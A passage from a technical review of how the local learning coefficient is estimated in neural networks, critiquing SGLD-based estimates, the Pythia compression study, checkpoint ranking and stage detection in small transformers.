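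The samplers were also tested on a language model, a four-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Estimates for a single attention head followed a consistent curve over training with RMSPropSGLD but not with SGLD. Because the true value is unknown, this shows stability but not accuracy.

Most applications need only the order of the estimates, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted the pairs of networks that each sampler ranked correctly. The two adaptive samplers again did best over the widest range of step sizes. In the class of about 10 million parameters, widths run from 500 to 2,000, and Aoyagi's formula gives coefficients between roughly 66,000 and 1.9 million. With coefficients this spread out, a sampler with random errors of 10% would rank most pairs correctly, but it would do much worse on two checkpoints whose coefficients differ by 3%.

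SGLD underestimates the lower coefficient and the adaptive samplers overestimate the higher one, so both widen the gap between special and generic points. These biases would exaggerate a difference in degeneracy but not reverse the ranking.

Theory does not yet explain why the estimator works. The standard proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance, but the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. Without this assumption, the discretized process can diverge at any step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem, and they think this success depends on which region a chain covers.

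They also point out a limitation of the benchmark. In a deep linear network, the coefficient is always half the number of independent constraints that define the perfect solutions near a point, but in general this value is only an upper bound. In Vaintrob's tanh network, for example, the perfect solutions satisfy 128 constraints, so the bound is 64, but the coefficient is about 5.65. The benchmark therefore contains no singularities of the kind that made the tanh network slow to reach its limit.

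### Following the rank of a network during training

In one experiment, the estimator's output changed in response to real changes in a network, although the coefficient it was meant to estimate stayed the same. Furman and Lau trained deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs, starting from very small weights. These networks learn the target one singular value at a time, so the loss falls in steps and the rank of the network's matrix rises from zero towards five.

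At each checkpoint, they relabelled the data with the network's own outputs, which makes the current weights a perfect solution. The estimate rose each time the loss fell, and they concluded that it can measure changes in a model's internal structure. (The changes were already visible in the training loss.)

Aoyagi's formula gives a learning coefficient of 12.5 at every rank from zero to five if the hidden layers have more than ten units. In that case, the increase in λ̂ must come from the finite scale of the measurement. Each chain took 100 steps of size 10⁻⁶, so noise moved each weight by only about 0.01. When all the weights are small, such changes barely affect the product of the matrices, and λ̂ stays far below 12.5. As the weights grow, the same changes affect the output more, and λ̂ rises.

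The estimates were useful for finding stages of training, as their defenders say, but their critics are right that the learning coefficient does not explain why.

### Other ways to estimate the coefficient

Estimators besides the usual one converge to the learning coefficient, and Takio and Suzuki compared several on small models. In one test, the model was a mixture of two Poisson distributions and the data came from just one. The model had three parameters and a true coefficient of 0.75. The results at 750 samples are below. The typical error is the root mean square error, computed from their bias and variance.

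| Estimator | Mean estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe, temperatures β₀ = 1 and 1.5 | 0.777 | 31% |
| Watanabe, temperatures β₀ = 1 and 5 | 0.773 | 12% |
| Watanabe, temperatures β₀ = 1 and 1,000 | 0.808 | 14% |
| Imai (variance of the loss) | 0.754 | 18% |
| Takio and Suzuki (empirical loss) | 0.758 | 9% |

Watanabe's method compares the average loss at two temperatures. Imai's uses the variance of the loss at one temperature. The new method subtracts the loss of the Bayesian predictions on the training data from the average loss at β = 1/log n, then divides the difference by log n. Its typical error was the smallest of the three, but it was still 9% with 250 samples per parameter and careful sampling of a three-parameter model.

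The new estimator was also less sensitive to sampling failures. In a test with a true coefficient of 1.25, one faulty run raised Imai's estimate from about 1.3 to 4.07 and the new one from about 1.2 to 1.59. Imai's estimator is more sensitive because it uses a variance, which an outlier affects quadratically, while the new one uses an average, which an outlier affects linearly. But the new method doesn't scale to language models because it requires samples from the ordinary posterior at β = 1. For Pythia-6.9B, that would mean an nβ of about 300 billion.

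The variance method doesn't need the loss at w*, which is an advantage for checkpoints. If the excess loss follows the gamma distribution described earlier, its variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² gives an estimate of λ. Cai (2026) adapted this method to small batches in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. Batch noise adds variance, which the factor (nβ)² magnifies, so Cai evaluates each sampled network on several independent batches and subtracts the variance between them.

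On two toy losses with λ = ½, the corrected estimator recovered the values expected at the finite temperature used. On networks trained to recognise digits, the uncorrected estimate fell between the 40th and 100th pass over the data in all five training runs, whereas the corrected estimate reached a low point in the middle of training and then rose. At the 40th pass, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance.

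Cai distinguishes this finite-scale quantity from the learning coefficient. The distinction matters when the loss near a checkpoint is exactly linear, with gradient g. The usual estimator then returns −(nβ)²|g|²/γ and the variance estimator returns the same number with a plus sign, but neither value describes a singularity.

Even at a true minimum, the two estimators can disagree widely. In a quadratic valley, a direction that contributes ½·s to the usual estimate contributes ½·s² to the variance estimate, where s = nβh/(nβh + γ) lies between 0 and 1. For the earlier valley with a million directions, the usual estimate at nβ = 1,000 is about 3,450, and the variance estimate is about 500. Both would approach 500,000 as nβ grows. Comparing the two at a language model checkpoint close to a minimum would take little compute, and a large gap would mean that many directions are only partly resolved.

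Another option is to extrapolate from estimates at several temperatures. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) assumes the bias is proportional to 1/log(nβ), fits a straight line to the estimates as a function of 1/log(nβ), and takes the line's value at zero. For w₁²·w₂², the estimates of 0.27 at nβ = 10 and 0.44 at nβ = 10⁶ extrapolate to 0.47, close to the true ½. For the million-direction valley, the estimates at nβ = 1,000 and 10,000 extrapolate to about 82,000 instead of 500,000. The method corrects bias from a logarithmic factor but not bias from many weak directions.

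### Checks without a known coefficient

For ordinary networks, researchers can still test whether the estimate changes as a complexity measure should. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a set of small labelled photographs. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and momentum from 0 to 0.9, one at a time, with five random seeds each. Researchers believe that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum push training towards simpler solutions. All three lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on new images, even where the networks could no longer be distinguished by training loss because it had reached zero.

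Older measures of flatness might also fall as the learning rate rises. In a direction with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so training is unstable if h exceeds 2/η. A higher learning rate lowers this limit and rules out steep minima. The estimated learning coefficient can then fall because the curvatures are smaller, even if the true coefficient is the same.

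A penalty on large weights also lowered the estimate, but the estimation procedure may have caused this. The sampler used the loss without the penalty, so the trained weights were not at a minimum of the sampled loss. A stronger penalty probably leaves a steeper slope at those weights, and a slope lowers the estimate, as shown earlier.

Lau and colleagues compared ordinary gradient descent on handwritten digits with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find a low local free energy instead of just a low loss. Across 80 training runs with each optimizer, entropy-SGD found solutions with lower estimated learning coefficients. This confirms that the estimator responds to local free energy, the quantity it is derived from. The estimates were around 1,000 for a network of 1.9 million parameters and varied little between runs. For the two-layer transformer, estimates from ten runs were also stable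 and a small fraction of the parameter count.

A low coefficient also need not mean that a network has learned a simple function. Lau and colleagues describe a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is ½ if the target is f₁ and 1/16 if it is f₂, because the model can represent the lookup table with a less precise value of w. They think the parameters of a real network act more like source code than like a weight that mixes two functions, which might tie the coefficient more closely to the simplicity of the function, but this is a conjecture.

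## The compression study of the Pythia language models

Nobody has derived the learning coefficient of a language model, so researchers can't check estimates against exact values as they did with deep linear networks. Urdshals and colleagues instead compared LLC estimates with how far they could compress Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, reasoning that a network with a low LLC should still work when its weights are stored less precisely. The largest networks on which Lau and colleagues had checked the estimator against exact values were 69 times smaller than the largest of these models.

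### A code whose length depends on the learning coefficient

The theory behind the study extends the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data, including the description of the model itself. Any probability distribution p defines a code in which an outcome x takes −log p(x) units of length. A sender can therefore transmit a data set in two parts, by first naming a distribution p and then sending the data in p's code. The redundancy is the excess over the length that the true distribution q would have given:

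R_n = (length of the name of p) + Σ log(q(x_i)/p(x_i)).

A model contains infinitely many distributions, so the sender and receiver agree in advance on a finite list. Every distribution in the model must be within a distance ε of one on the list. Distance here is the average extra code length per outcome. Each entry gets a name of length log(total parameter volume / volume of parameter settings within ε of that entry), so entries with a larger volume of settings near them get shorter names.

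A finer list gives a better fit but longer names. The best compromise is to shrink ε in proportion to 1/n, which keeps the total cost of the imperfect fit bounded as n grows. The length of the name then follows from the volume law with ε proportional to 1/n:

R_n = λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded remainder.

These are the complexity terms of Watanabe's free energy formula.

Like Watanabe's theorem, this one bounds the remainder only for a fixed model as n grows. It also assumes that the samples are independent, that some parameter setting reproduces q exactly, that there are finitely many possible outcomes, and that every distribution in the model gives each outcome at least a fixed positive probability. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language and suggest treating each context window, here 2,048 tokens, as one sample.

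The proof's bound on the remainder depends on the probability floor f. The proof compares the volumes around two nearby distributions, and this comparison can be off by a factor of about (1/(2f²))^λ. If the outcomes are 50,000 possible tokens, f is below 1/50,000, so the proof leaves the code length uncertain by at least 21λ nats, while the leading term for 300 billion tokens is 26λ. If the outcomes are whole windows, the uncertainty exceeds 44,000λ nats and the leading term is 19λ. The actual remainder may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

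### From code length to bits per weight

This code can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the volume around every entry on the list. Engineers instead compress networks by quantization, which rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. Urdshals and colleagues connect the code to quantization with an argument they describe as less formal.

Suppose the grid has spacing h, so that each grid cell has a volume of about h^d. If the loss is to rise by no more than ε anywhere in the cell around w*, the cell must fit inside the region of volume V(ε) where the excess loss is at most ε. They replace this condition with the weaker one that the cell's volume is no larger than V(ε). Setting the two volumes equal, with V(ε) ≈ ε^λ, gives h = ε^(λ/d). A grid with spacing h has about 1/h levels per weight, so the number of bits per weight is

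b* = (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε), plus a remainder that they treat as small.

Comparing volumes ignores the shape of the region. For example, the loss K = w₁² on two weights doesn't depend on w₂. Here λ = ½, so the formula gives ¼·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But rounding w₁ to a grid with spacing h can raise the loss by up to h²/4, so h can be at most 2√ε. Using that spacing for both weights takes about ½·log₂(1/ε) bits each, the same as for the regular loss w₁² + w₂², whose coefficient is twice as large.

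The formula would be right for a scheme that used no bits for w₂. But the experiments used the same number of levels for every weight, which gains nothing from this kind of degeneracy.

### The experiment

Urdshals and colleagues studied nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. They left out later checkpoints from the 143,000-step runs because the original training appeared to be unstable. Over the range they used, the smallest model's cumulative training data grew from about 300 to 13,500 tokens per parameter, and the largest model's grew from 0.6 to 27.

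To quantize a checkpoint, they clipped every weight to a range symmetric around zero and rounded it to one of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values, including zero. For each n_q, they searched for the range that gave the lowest loss. The critical n_q is the smallest n_q for which the loss rises by no more than ε. A network with a higher critical n_q is less compressible.

The study uses ε = 0.5 because the curves of loss against n_q bend at about that point. A loss increase of 0.5 is large for a language model. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token falls by 39%.

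The study estimated the LLC with nβ = 30, a localization strength of γ = 300, and four sampling chains per estimate. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor. The study used smaller step sizes for larger models, which affects how far the sampler can travel. The last column below gives the variance that a weight in a nearly flat direction would reach by the end of a run under the plain SGLD update, as a share of its long-run variance.

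| Pythia models | Step size | Steps per chain | Share of long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 10⁻³ | 200 | 100% |
| 31M, 70M | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 100% |
| 160M, 410M | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | more than 99% |
| 1B, 1.4B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 59% |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 26% |
| 6.9B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9% |

Urdshals and colleagues use a preconditioned sampler that rescales the steps, so the true shares may differ. Still, a gap of this size makes it risky to compare estimates between small and large Pythia models. They compare checkpoints of a single model, though, and kept the settings the same within each model.

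### Results

During training, both the estimated LLC and the critical n_q rose, so later checkpoints were less compressible. Straight lines fitted to critical n_q against estimated LLC had R² values of 0.98 or more, where R² is the share of the variation that a line accounts for. Each fit leaves out some checkpoints, which the plots show as faint points, and the study doesn't state a rule for choosing which to leave out.

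The other ways of compressing or disturbing the networks gave weaker results:

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Quantization with the best cut-off | straight line over selected checkpoints, R² ≥ 0.98 |
| Quantization with the largest weight as cut-off | critical n_q rises, but lines fit worse |
| Factorization of weight matrices | the share of parameters needed mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the 6.9B model |
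| Noise in proportion to each weight | the tolerated noise mostly falls, as expected |
| Equal noise on every weight | no simple relation |
| Removal of attention heads | curves too irregular to compare |

For factorization, the researchers replaced some weight matrices with products of thinner ones by discarding the smallest singular values. They did not factorize the first and last layers, neighbouring layers or the embedding matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back. In the smaller models the embedding matrices hold most of the parameters, so the compressed versions of these models were always nearly as large as the originals.

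The study removed attention heads by setting randomly chosen ones to zero, then retrained the model for 1,000 steps and recorded the lowest training loss in that time. This is a less direct test of the LLC than rounding, because the LLC describes settings near the original weights and retraining can move a network away from them.

The failure with equal noise is more surprising because that test most resembles the estimator. If the loss had no influence, the local posterior would be exactly this kind of noise. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that changes in the size of the weights during training probably affected this result. If so, they may also have affected quantization, since a network with larger weights needs more levels to keep the same spacing between them.

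### Two curves that rise together

Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted critical n_q against the training step and found curves similar to those against the LLC. They say this is expected, because the LLC increases with the training step. But the similarity also means that the LLC plots add little to the plots against the training step.

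Such curves easily produce a high R². For example, the logarithm and the cube root of the training step have no special connection, but a straight line fitted to them at steps 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 90,000 has an R² of 0.965. Leaving out either the first or the last checkpoint raises it to about 0.98.

The study lacks two comparisons that would separate the LLC from training time. The first would compare the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, but it would need more precise measurements because the critical n_q can only be an even number. The second would train several models on the same amount of data in different ways and check whether those with higher LLC estimates are harder to compress.

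The omissions raise a similar concern. The quantization plots leave out the 14M and 70M models at step 90,000 because the procedure failed on them. For factorization, Urdshals and colleagues dropped the 14M model at that step because its estimated LLC was very large. They attribute the estimate to unstable training and may be right, but dropping a checkpoint for its extreme estimate makes the correlation look more reliable than it is.

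### The number of levels and its logarithm

Equation (9) implies that the number of bits, log₂(n_q), is proportional to λ, so n_q should grow exponentially with λ. But the plots show n_q itself on a linear axis, and Urdshals and colleagues describe the straight line as "expected from (9)".

This mismatch alone doesn't refute the formula, because a short piece of an exponential is nearly straight. If n_q doubles over the fitted range, a line fitted to four evenly spaced points on an exact exponential has an R² of 0.99. For the same reason, the fit can't confirm the formula either, and the sizes of the numbers are strong evidence against it.

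At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula reduces to b* = λ/d. The LLC is at most d/2, so by this formula no network should need more than half a bit per weight. The coarsest grid that keeps any information has three values (negative, zero and positive) and takes 1.6 bits per weight. Every measured value is therefore more than three times the formula's maximum.

The slope is even further off. For Pythia-6.9B, raising the critical n_q from 20 to 22 would require the LLC to rise by about 950 million. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates "on the order of hundreds" for all their models, so a rise in the estimates can't visibly change n_q through this formula.

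The discrepancy comes from the constant in the volume law, which the formula drops. Consider a quadratic valley whose curvatures add up to T. Rounding with spacing h shifts each weight by a random amount with variance h²/12, which raises the loss by about T·h²/24. If the weights span a range of width r, the number of bits per weight is

½·log₂(1/ε) + ½·log₂(T/24) + log₂(r).

For a regular model, the formula gives the first term. If T is 25,000 and r is 1, that term is half a bit at ε = 0.5, and the dropped terms add about 5 bits.

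The exponent λ describes how b* changes as the tolerance ε shrinks, not how large b* is at any one tolerance. Halving ε should add λ/d bits per weight, which is half a bit for a regular model. Urdshals and colleagues repeated their measurements at three tolerances and report that the curves look alike, but they didn't use the differences between the curves to estimate λ/d. That estimate would need small tolerances and a compression scheme that can use fewer bits for flat directions than for steep ones.

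### How the correlation could arise without the coefficient

The quadratic valley also offers an alternative explanation for the straight lines. Its LLC is d/2 for any T, as long as every curvature is positive, but the critical n_q and λ̂ can both increase with T. The spacing that raises the loss by ε is √(24ε/T), so the critical n_q is proportional to r·√T. When the pull dominates, λ̂ is about (nβ/2γ)·T, or T/20 at the study's settings.

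If training makes the valley four times steeper, λ̂ quadruples and the critical n_q doubles, although the true LLC hasn't changed. A straight line fitted to λ̂ and the critical n_q at four evenly spaced values of T has an R² of 0.99. A straight line in the Pythia plots could therefore reflect growing curvature alone.

This model assumes small disturbances, and a loss increase of 0.5 may be too large for it. But it still shows what we can conclude from the correlation. Rounding and sampling are both ways to test how much the loss rises when the weights are disturbed, and they agree fairly well on which checkpoints are more fragile. This agreement suggests that the estimates aren't merely sampling noise, but it doesn't indicate how close λ̂ is to the LLC.

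### Estimates in the hundreds

Taken literally, the estimates imply very short descriptions. If Pythia-6.9B had a learning coefficient of 300, the leading term of the code length for its 300 billion training tokens would be λ·log n = 7,900 nats, or 1.4 kilobytes. If the network were a regular model, the same term would be 16 gigabytes.

A network that writes grammatical English and recites facts surely needs more than half a page to describe it. Either the true coefficient is far larger than the estimates, or the remainder accounts for nearly all of the description. Urdshals and colleagues list the size of the estimates among the serious problems with current practice, under the heading "Unrealistic values for large networks".

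At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' loss is on average 3.3 nats per token higher than the trained network's, nearly seven times the tolerance used for quantization. They would do no better than uniform guessing at an estimate of 264, compared with 88 in the earlier example.

This could explain why the estimates are in the hundreds for models of such different sizes. If the noise ruins every network's predictions, the sampled loss is about the same for all of them, and λ̂ is roughly 30 times the gap between that loss and the trained network's loss. The estimate would then rise during training because the trained network's loss falls. Publishing the average loss of the sampled networks would show whether this happens.

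Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) later found something close to this in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, they ran SGLD on all 154 public checkpoints, with a task in which the model must predict closing brackets. At the last checkpoint, the trained network's loss was 1.38 nats and the sampled networks' average loss was 10.56, close to the 10.8 of uniform guessing. Over all checkpoints, the estimate for the full model had a correlation of about 0.99 with minus the trained network's loss.

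Ji and colleagues used very different settings from the compression study, with nβ = 1.77 and γ = 0.1 for the full model. The explanation also works less well over the period that Urdshals and colleagues studied. Assuming a constant sampled loss accounted for 86% and 92% of the variation in the estimates on two versions of the task, but only 18% and 49% from step 2,000 onwards.

They also tried settings closer to common practice, with γ = 100 and nβ of 636 or 1,700, on five single components and the full model at four checkpoints. The sampler never ended where the model's predictions were preserved, which they defined partly as a change in loss of at most 0.1 nats. Most of the estimates were negative. Keeping the sampler close enough would have required a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss has almost no influence on where the sampler goes. The compression study's γ of 300 is far below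 this, though its preconditioning and different nβ prevent a direct comparison.

### Small models and the tokens-per-parameter objection

Urdshals and colleagues report that the estimated LLC rises smoothly during training in every model except those with 14 to 70 million parameters. These small models have the most tokens per parameter, up to 13,500 for the smallest at step 90,000. If the estimates were unreliable because of too little data per parameter, these models should have given the cleanest curves and the 6.9-billion-parameter model the worst.

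This is weak evidence, because a smooth curve can be inaccurate and the true LLC of a small network may change irregularly. The small models also had the largest sampler steps, and at least one of those models may have been unstable in training. But the pattern doesn't support the simplest form of the objection. It fits better with the fact that the estimator uses the step size but not the number of training tokens.

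### Who ran the check, and what others have measured

Urdshals and colleagues call their result an independent check on the estimates. It is independent in one respect, since quantization requires no sampler, temperature or localization strength. But two of the five coauthors, Lau and Murfet, had introduced the estimator, and the other three worked at Timaeus, the research organization that develops the standard software for it. The UK AI Security Institute, where Lau worked, funded the project. Another group could repeat the study, since the Pythia checkpoints are public.

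The study acknowledges gaps in the theory of SGLD and reports that Watanabe's recommended temperature didn't give stable estimates at its settings. Since the estimate changes with temperature, the study treats it as meaningful only up to that unknown effect. Its comparisons across checkpoints rest on the hypothesis that the effect doesn't distort the differences. The study also notes that its framework doesn't explain capabilities gained after pretraining, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

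Other measurements on models above a billion parameters are scarce and address different questions. Chen and Murfet used the same 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to study the effect of temperature. Ji and colleagues mention an application of the LLC and related methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a network that scores other models' answers), but their own study doesn't compress any networks, so it isn't a replication.

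The compression study tests whether an LLC estimate at this scale settles on a definite value. Ji and colleagues computed the curvature of the loss for each of the 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia-1B, which let them calculate the quadratic part of the estimate at any temperature without a sampler. If the estimate counted constrained directions, it should level off as nβ/γ grows. For a typical component, it instead grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in nβ/γ between 10⁴ and 10⁶ (in units scaled to the size of the weights), and faster outside that range. They found no plateau, because the curvatures run from large to tiny without a gap. The measurements cover single components on one synthetic task, but at every temperature they tried, the estimate depended on where the cut between steep and flat directions fell.

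## Comparing checkpoints of the same model

Researchers who estimate LLCs in transformers generally concede that their estimates may be far from the true coefficients. Their main reply is that accuracy doesn't matter as long as the estimates rank one model's checkpoints correctly. Lau and colleagues made this modest claim when they introduced the estimator, and Wang and colleagues rely on it when they compare attention heads. The reply is sound if the bias preserves the ranking, so we need to know when it does and how much evidence there is that it does in real networks.

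### What a correct ranking requires

The estimate at a checkpoint is λ̂ = λ + b, where b is the bias. The estimates rank two checkpoints correctly if b is the same at both, if b is larger where λ is larger, or if b falls by less than λ rises. For example, an estimator that always returned one hundredth of the true coefficient would rank checkpoints correctly, though its values would be far too low to use as measurements.

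The estimator's bias depends on the network's curvatures, the loss the sampler follows, nβ, γ, the step size and the length of the run. A fair comparison therefore needs the same architecture, data and sampler settings at every checkpoint. Researchers can hold all of these fixed, but the bias still changes as training reshapes the loss.

An earlier example showed that changing nβ can reverse the order of two networks. A second example shows how the bias contributes. Suppose γ = 1, basin A has 100 directions of curvature 100, basin B has 1,000 directions of curvature 0.001, and all other directions are exactly flat.

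| nβ | Estimate in basin A | Estimate in basin B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 15 |
| 111 | 50 | 50 |
| 10⁴ | 50 | 455 |
| limit (the true LLC) | 50 | 500 |

At nβ = 30, the bias is almost zero in A and −485 in B. The true coefficient is only 450 higher in B, so the estimate ranks the two basins in the wrong order. If a network moved from A to B during training, a researcher using nβ = 30 would report that it had become simpler, while one using nβ = 10⁴ would report that it had become more complex.

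In the formula, each direction's contribution rises with its curvature. So if we list the curvatures of two checkpoints from largest to smallest, and every entry in the first list is at least as large as its counterpart in the second, the first checkpoint's estimate is at least as high at any nβ and γ. The order can reverse only if the lists cross, as they do here, because A's curved directions are steeper but B has more of them. Estimating the LLC of both checkpoints at several values of nβ would reveal a crossing that reverses the order within that range, but not a crossing among still flatter directions.

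However, even if the estimates rank the checkpoints in the same order at every setting, their LLCs may be in a different order, because steeper curvature raises the estimate at every setting without changing the LLC.

### How finely the published studies resolve the loss

Two studies that compare checkpoints report enough settings to calculate the estimates they would have given for basins A and B. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) follows a small language model and a small regression network through training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland et al., 2025) compares networks trained on different numbers of tasks. The fourth column gives the curvature at which a direction adds half of its full contribution.

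| Experiment | nβ | γ | Half-contribution curvature | Basin A (true LLC 50) | Basin B (true LLC 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | 22 | 100 | 4.6 | 48 | 0.1 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 67 | 67 | 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 30 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 50 | 2.4 |

A ranks far above B in all three settings. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to m/log m, where m is the sampler's batch size. They used m = 100, the largest batch that fitted in memory, so their hardware determined how finely they could resolve the loss.

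In the third row, γ is so weak that run length matters more than γ does. Carroll and colleagues ran chains of 4,000 steps of size 0.00005 and discarded the first 2,500. Under the plain update rule, a chain can't spread out fully along a flat direction in that time. With longer runs, the half-contribution curvature would be 0.0003, and basin B would score 375 instead of 2.4.

The published orderings may still be right, since real checkpoints may not differ in the way that A and B do. But these estimates rank checkpoints by their steeper directions, and the ranking carries over to the true LLC only if the contribution of the flatter directions changes the same way.

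### Stages in two small transformers

Finding when a network changes during training requires even less than a correct ranking of its checkpoints. If λ̂ were a smooth increasing function of λ, the two would level off at the same points in training, whatever the scale of the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus in λ̂ to divide training into stages.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model and a regression network. The language model had two layers, no feed-forward blocks and about 3 million parameters. The regression network, with about 50,000 parameters, read pairs of inputs and outputs that followed an unknown linear rule and predicted the output for the next input. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve and marked a boundary between stages wherever its slope against the logarithm of the training step was zero or close to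 it. Then they used measures that don't involve the LLC to search each stage for changes.

| Stage | Training steps | Change found by other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | learns which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | begins to use token positions; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | two first-layer attention heads start to attend to the previous token |
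| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | two second-layer heads become induction heads; predictions late in a text improve |
| Language 5 | after 17,000 | none found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | learns to predict zero whatever the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | gets worse on unusually large inputs; weights in the last normalization layer collapse towards zero |
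| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | the collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | after 320,000 | none found |

(An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it then.)

Some of the matches are close. Around the language model's first boundary, its predictions came nearest to those of a table of two-token frequencies, with a score 0.3 nats above the best achievable. The regression network's predictions came closest to zero slightly after the end of its first stage.

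Hoogland and colleagues, though, used the estimate to place the boundaries and then looked for changes in behaviour, with many possible measures to choose from. Their design does not show how often they would have found an interpretable change between boundaries placed at random. They also acknowledge that the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time axis and the tolerance for a nonzero slope. Once they had fixed these choices, the procedure needed no further judgement. It found the same first four stages of the language model in five training runs with different random seeds, and split the last stage further in three of them.

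The estimate changed along with the network's behaviour, not before it. Hoogland and colleagues found in a direct measure of the weights that the heads that would later form the induction circuit had already begun to interact in the second stage, before attention patterns or outputs measurably changed. They write in their title that degeneracy "drives" development, but they call the evidence for a link preliminary and leave the question of cause to future work.

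They also compared λ̂ with two classical measures of curvature in the regression network, the sum of the curvatures and the largest curvature. This tests whether λ̂ merely reflects the sum of the curvatures, as it would in a quadratic valley with a strong pull. From about step 20,000 the curvature measures fell while λ̂ was still rising, and from about step 120,000 they rose while λ̂ was falling. The curvature measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries. In this network, then, λ̂ contains information that those two measures lack, though that information isn't necessarily the LLC.

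Tests at other settings were partial. On some checkpoints, switching to a loss that satisfies the theory's definition of a likelihood changed the estimate at the final checkpoint but not the order of the estimates. Batch size had a negligible effect, as did data set size above some threshold. To find settings that gave stable chains, Hoogland and colleagues swept the temperature, the pull and the step size at the end of training, then checked their chosen settings on some earlier checkpoints. They don't report whether the stage boundaries move when nβ changes.

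Their sampler also reused the same random noise and the same sequence of batches at every checkpoint. Errors shared by neighbouring checkpoints then partly cancel in the difference between their estimates, which makes the curve smoother. This advantage of relative comparisons doesn't depend on the theory.

### Single attention heads

Wang and colleagues studied the same kind of two-layer language model one attention head at a time. Their "refined" LLC has two forms, which can be combined. For the weight-refined LLC, they freeze all the weights outside one component and sample only the weights inside it. For the data-refined LLC, they leave the network as it is but measure the loss on a different data set, such as computer code.

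In this comparison, all the heads come from one checkpoint and perform the same kind of computation on the same data. Each estimate is nβ times the rise in loss above the same starting value. So neither the training step nor the trained network's loss can explain why one head scores higher than another.

They sorted the heads by behaviour into those that attend to the previous token, those that attend to the current token, induction heads, and the rest. They called the last group multigram heads, because removing one mostly harms the prediction of common token sequences, or multigrams. They also ran a standard clustering algorithm on the weight-refined curves, without any information about behaviour, and the clusters matched these types. In the second layer, heads with higher estimates tended to have memorized more multigrams, while heads with lower estimates tended to carry out simple procedures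 such as matching brackets.

This result is stronger than a correlation between two rising curves, but it depends on how each head's estimate changed during training. Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads confidently from the estimates at the end of training alone. They used the scale, shape and turning points of each curve, so the clustering doesn't establish that the order of the final values is correct.

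Two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a much higher data-refined estimate on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. To check, they removed each head in turn and looked at the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate on code, those passages contained more punctuation and special characters.

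Wang and colleagues used a longer chain of reasoning to find a circuit that nobody had described before. They suspected that the first-layer multigram heads stopped handling simple token sequences as the network learned complex ones. To test this, they used the predictions of a one-layer transformer as a data set of simple patterns. On that data, the estimates for the first-layer multigram heads began to fall in the third stage, while those for second-layer heads rose. They inferred that the first-layer heads were starting to supply information to the second layer.

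Interventions supported the inference. One second-layer head specializes in closing brackets. Wang and colleagues replaced only the signal this head received from the first-layer multigram heads with an average signal. Late in training, this harmed the prediction of nested brackets, which requires coordination between layers, and the harm began when they had predicted. The effect on unnested brackets was small by the end of training. A measure of how strongly the layers' weights interact also began to rise in the fourth stage, after the estimates had started to diverge.

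Among these studies, this result comes closest to showing that the estimate moves before an independent sign of the same change. It comes from one line of investigation in one small architecture, and the lead is roughly one stage. It does show that changes in the estimate can guide a search for mechanisms, but the evidence for the circuit itself comes from the interventions.

Comparing two heads on code satisfies the "same data" condition, but comparing one head's estimate on code with its estimate on text does not, because the two losses have different curvatures and so different biases. When Wang and colleagues say they believe the order of heads is correct, they offer no test at other temperatures. They appeal instead to earlier work in which the estimates proved useful. One of the main examples is the study by Hoogland and colleagues, which has several of the same authors and uses nearly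 the same network.

### A solution that appears and then fades

Carroll and colleagues used the LLC to explain why a network might abandon a general solution for a specialized one. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on regression problems like those above. Each problem used one of M hidden rules, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768 across networks. One further network was trained with a new rule for every problem. All the networks started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps.

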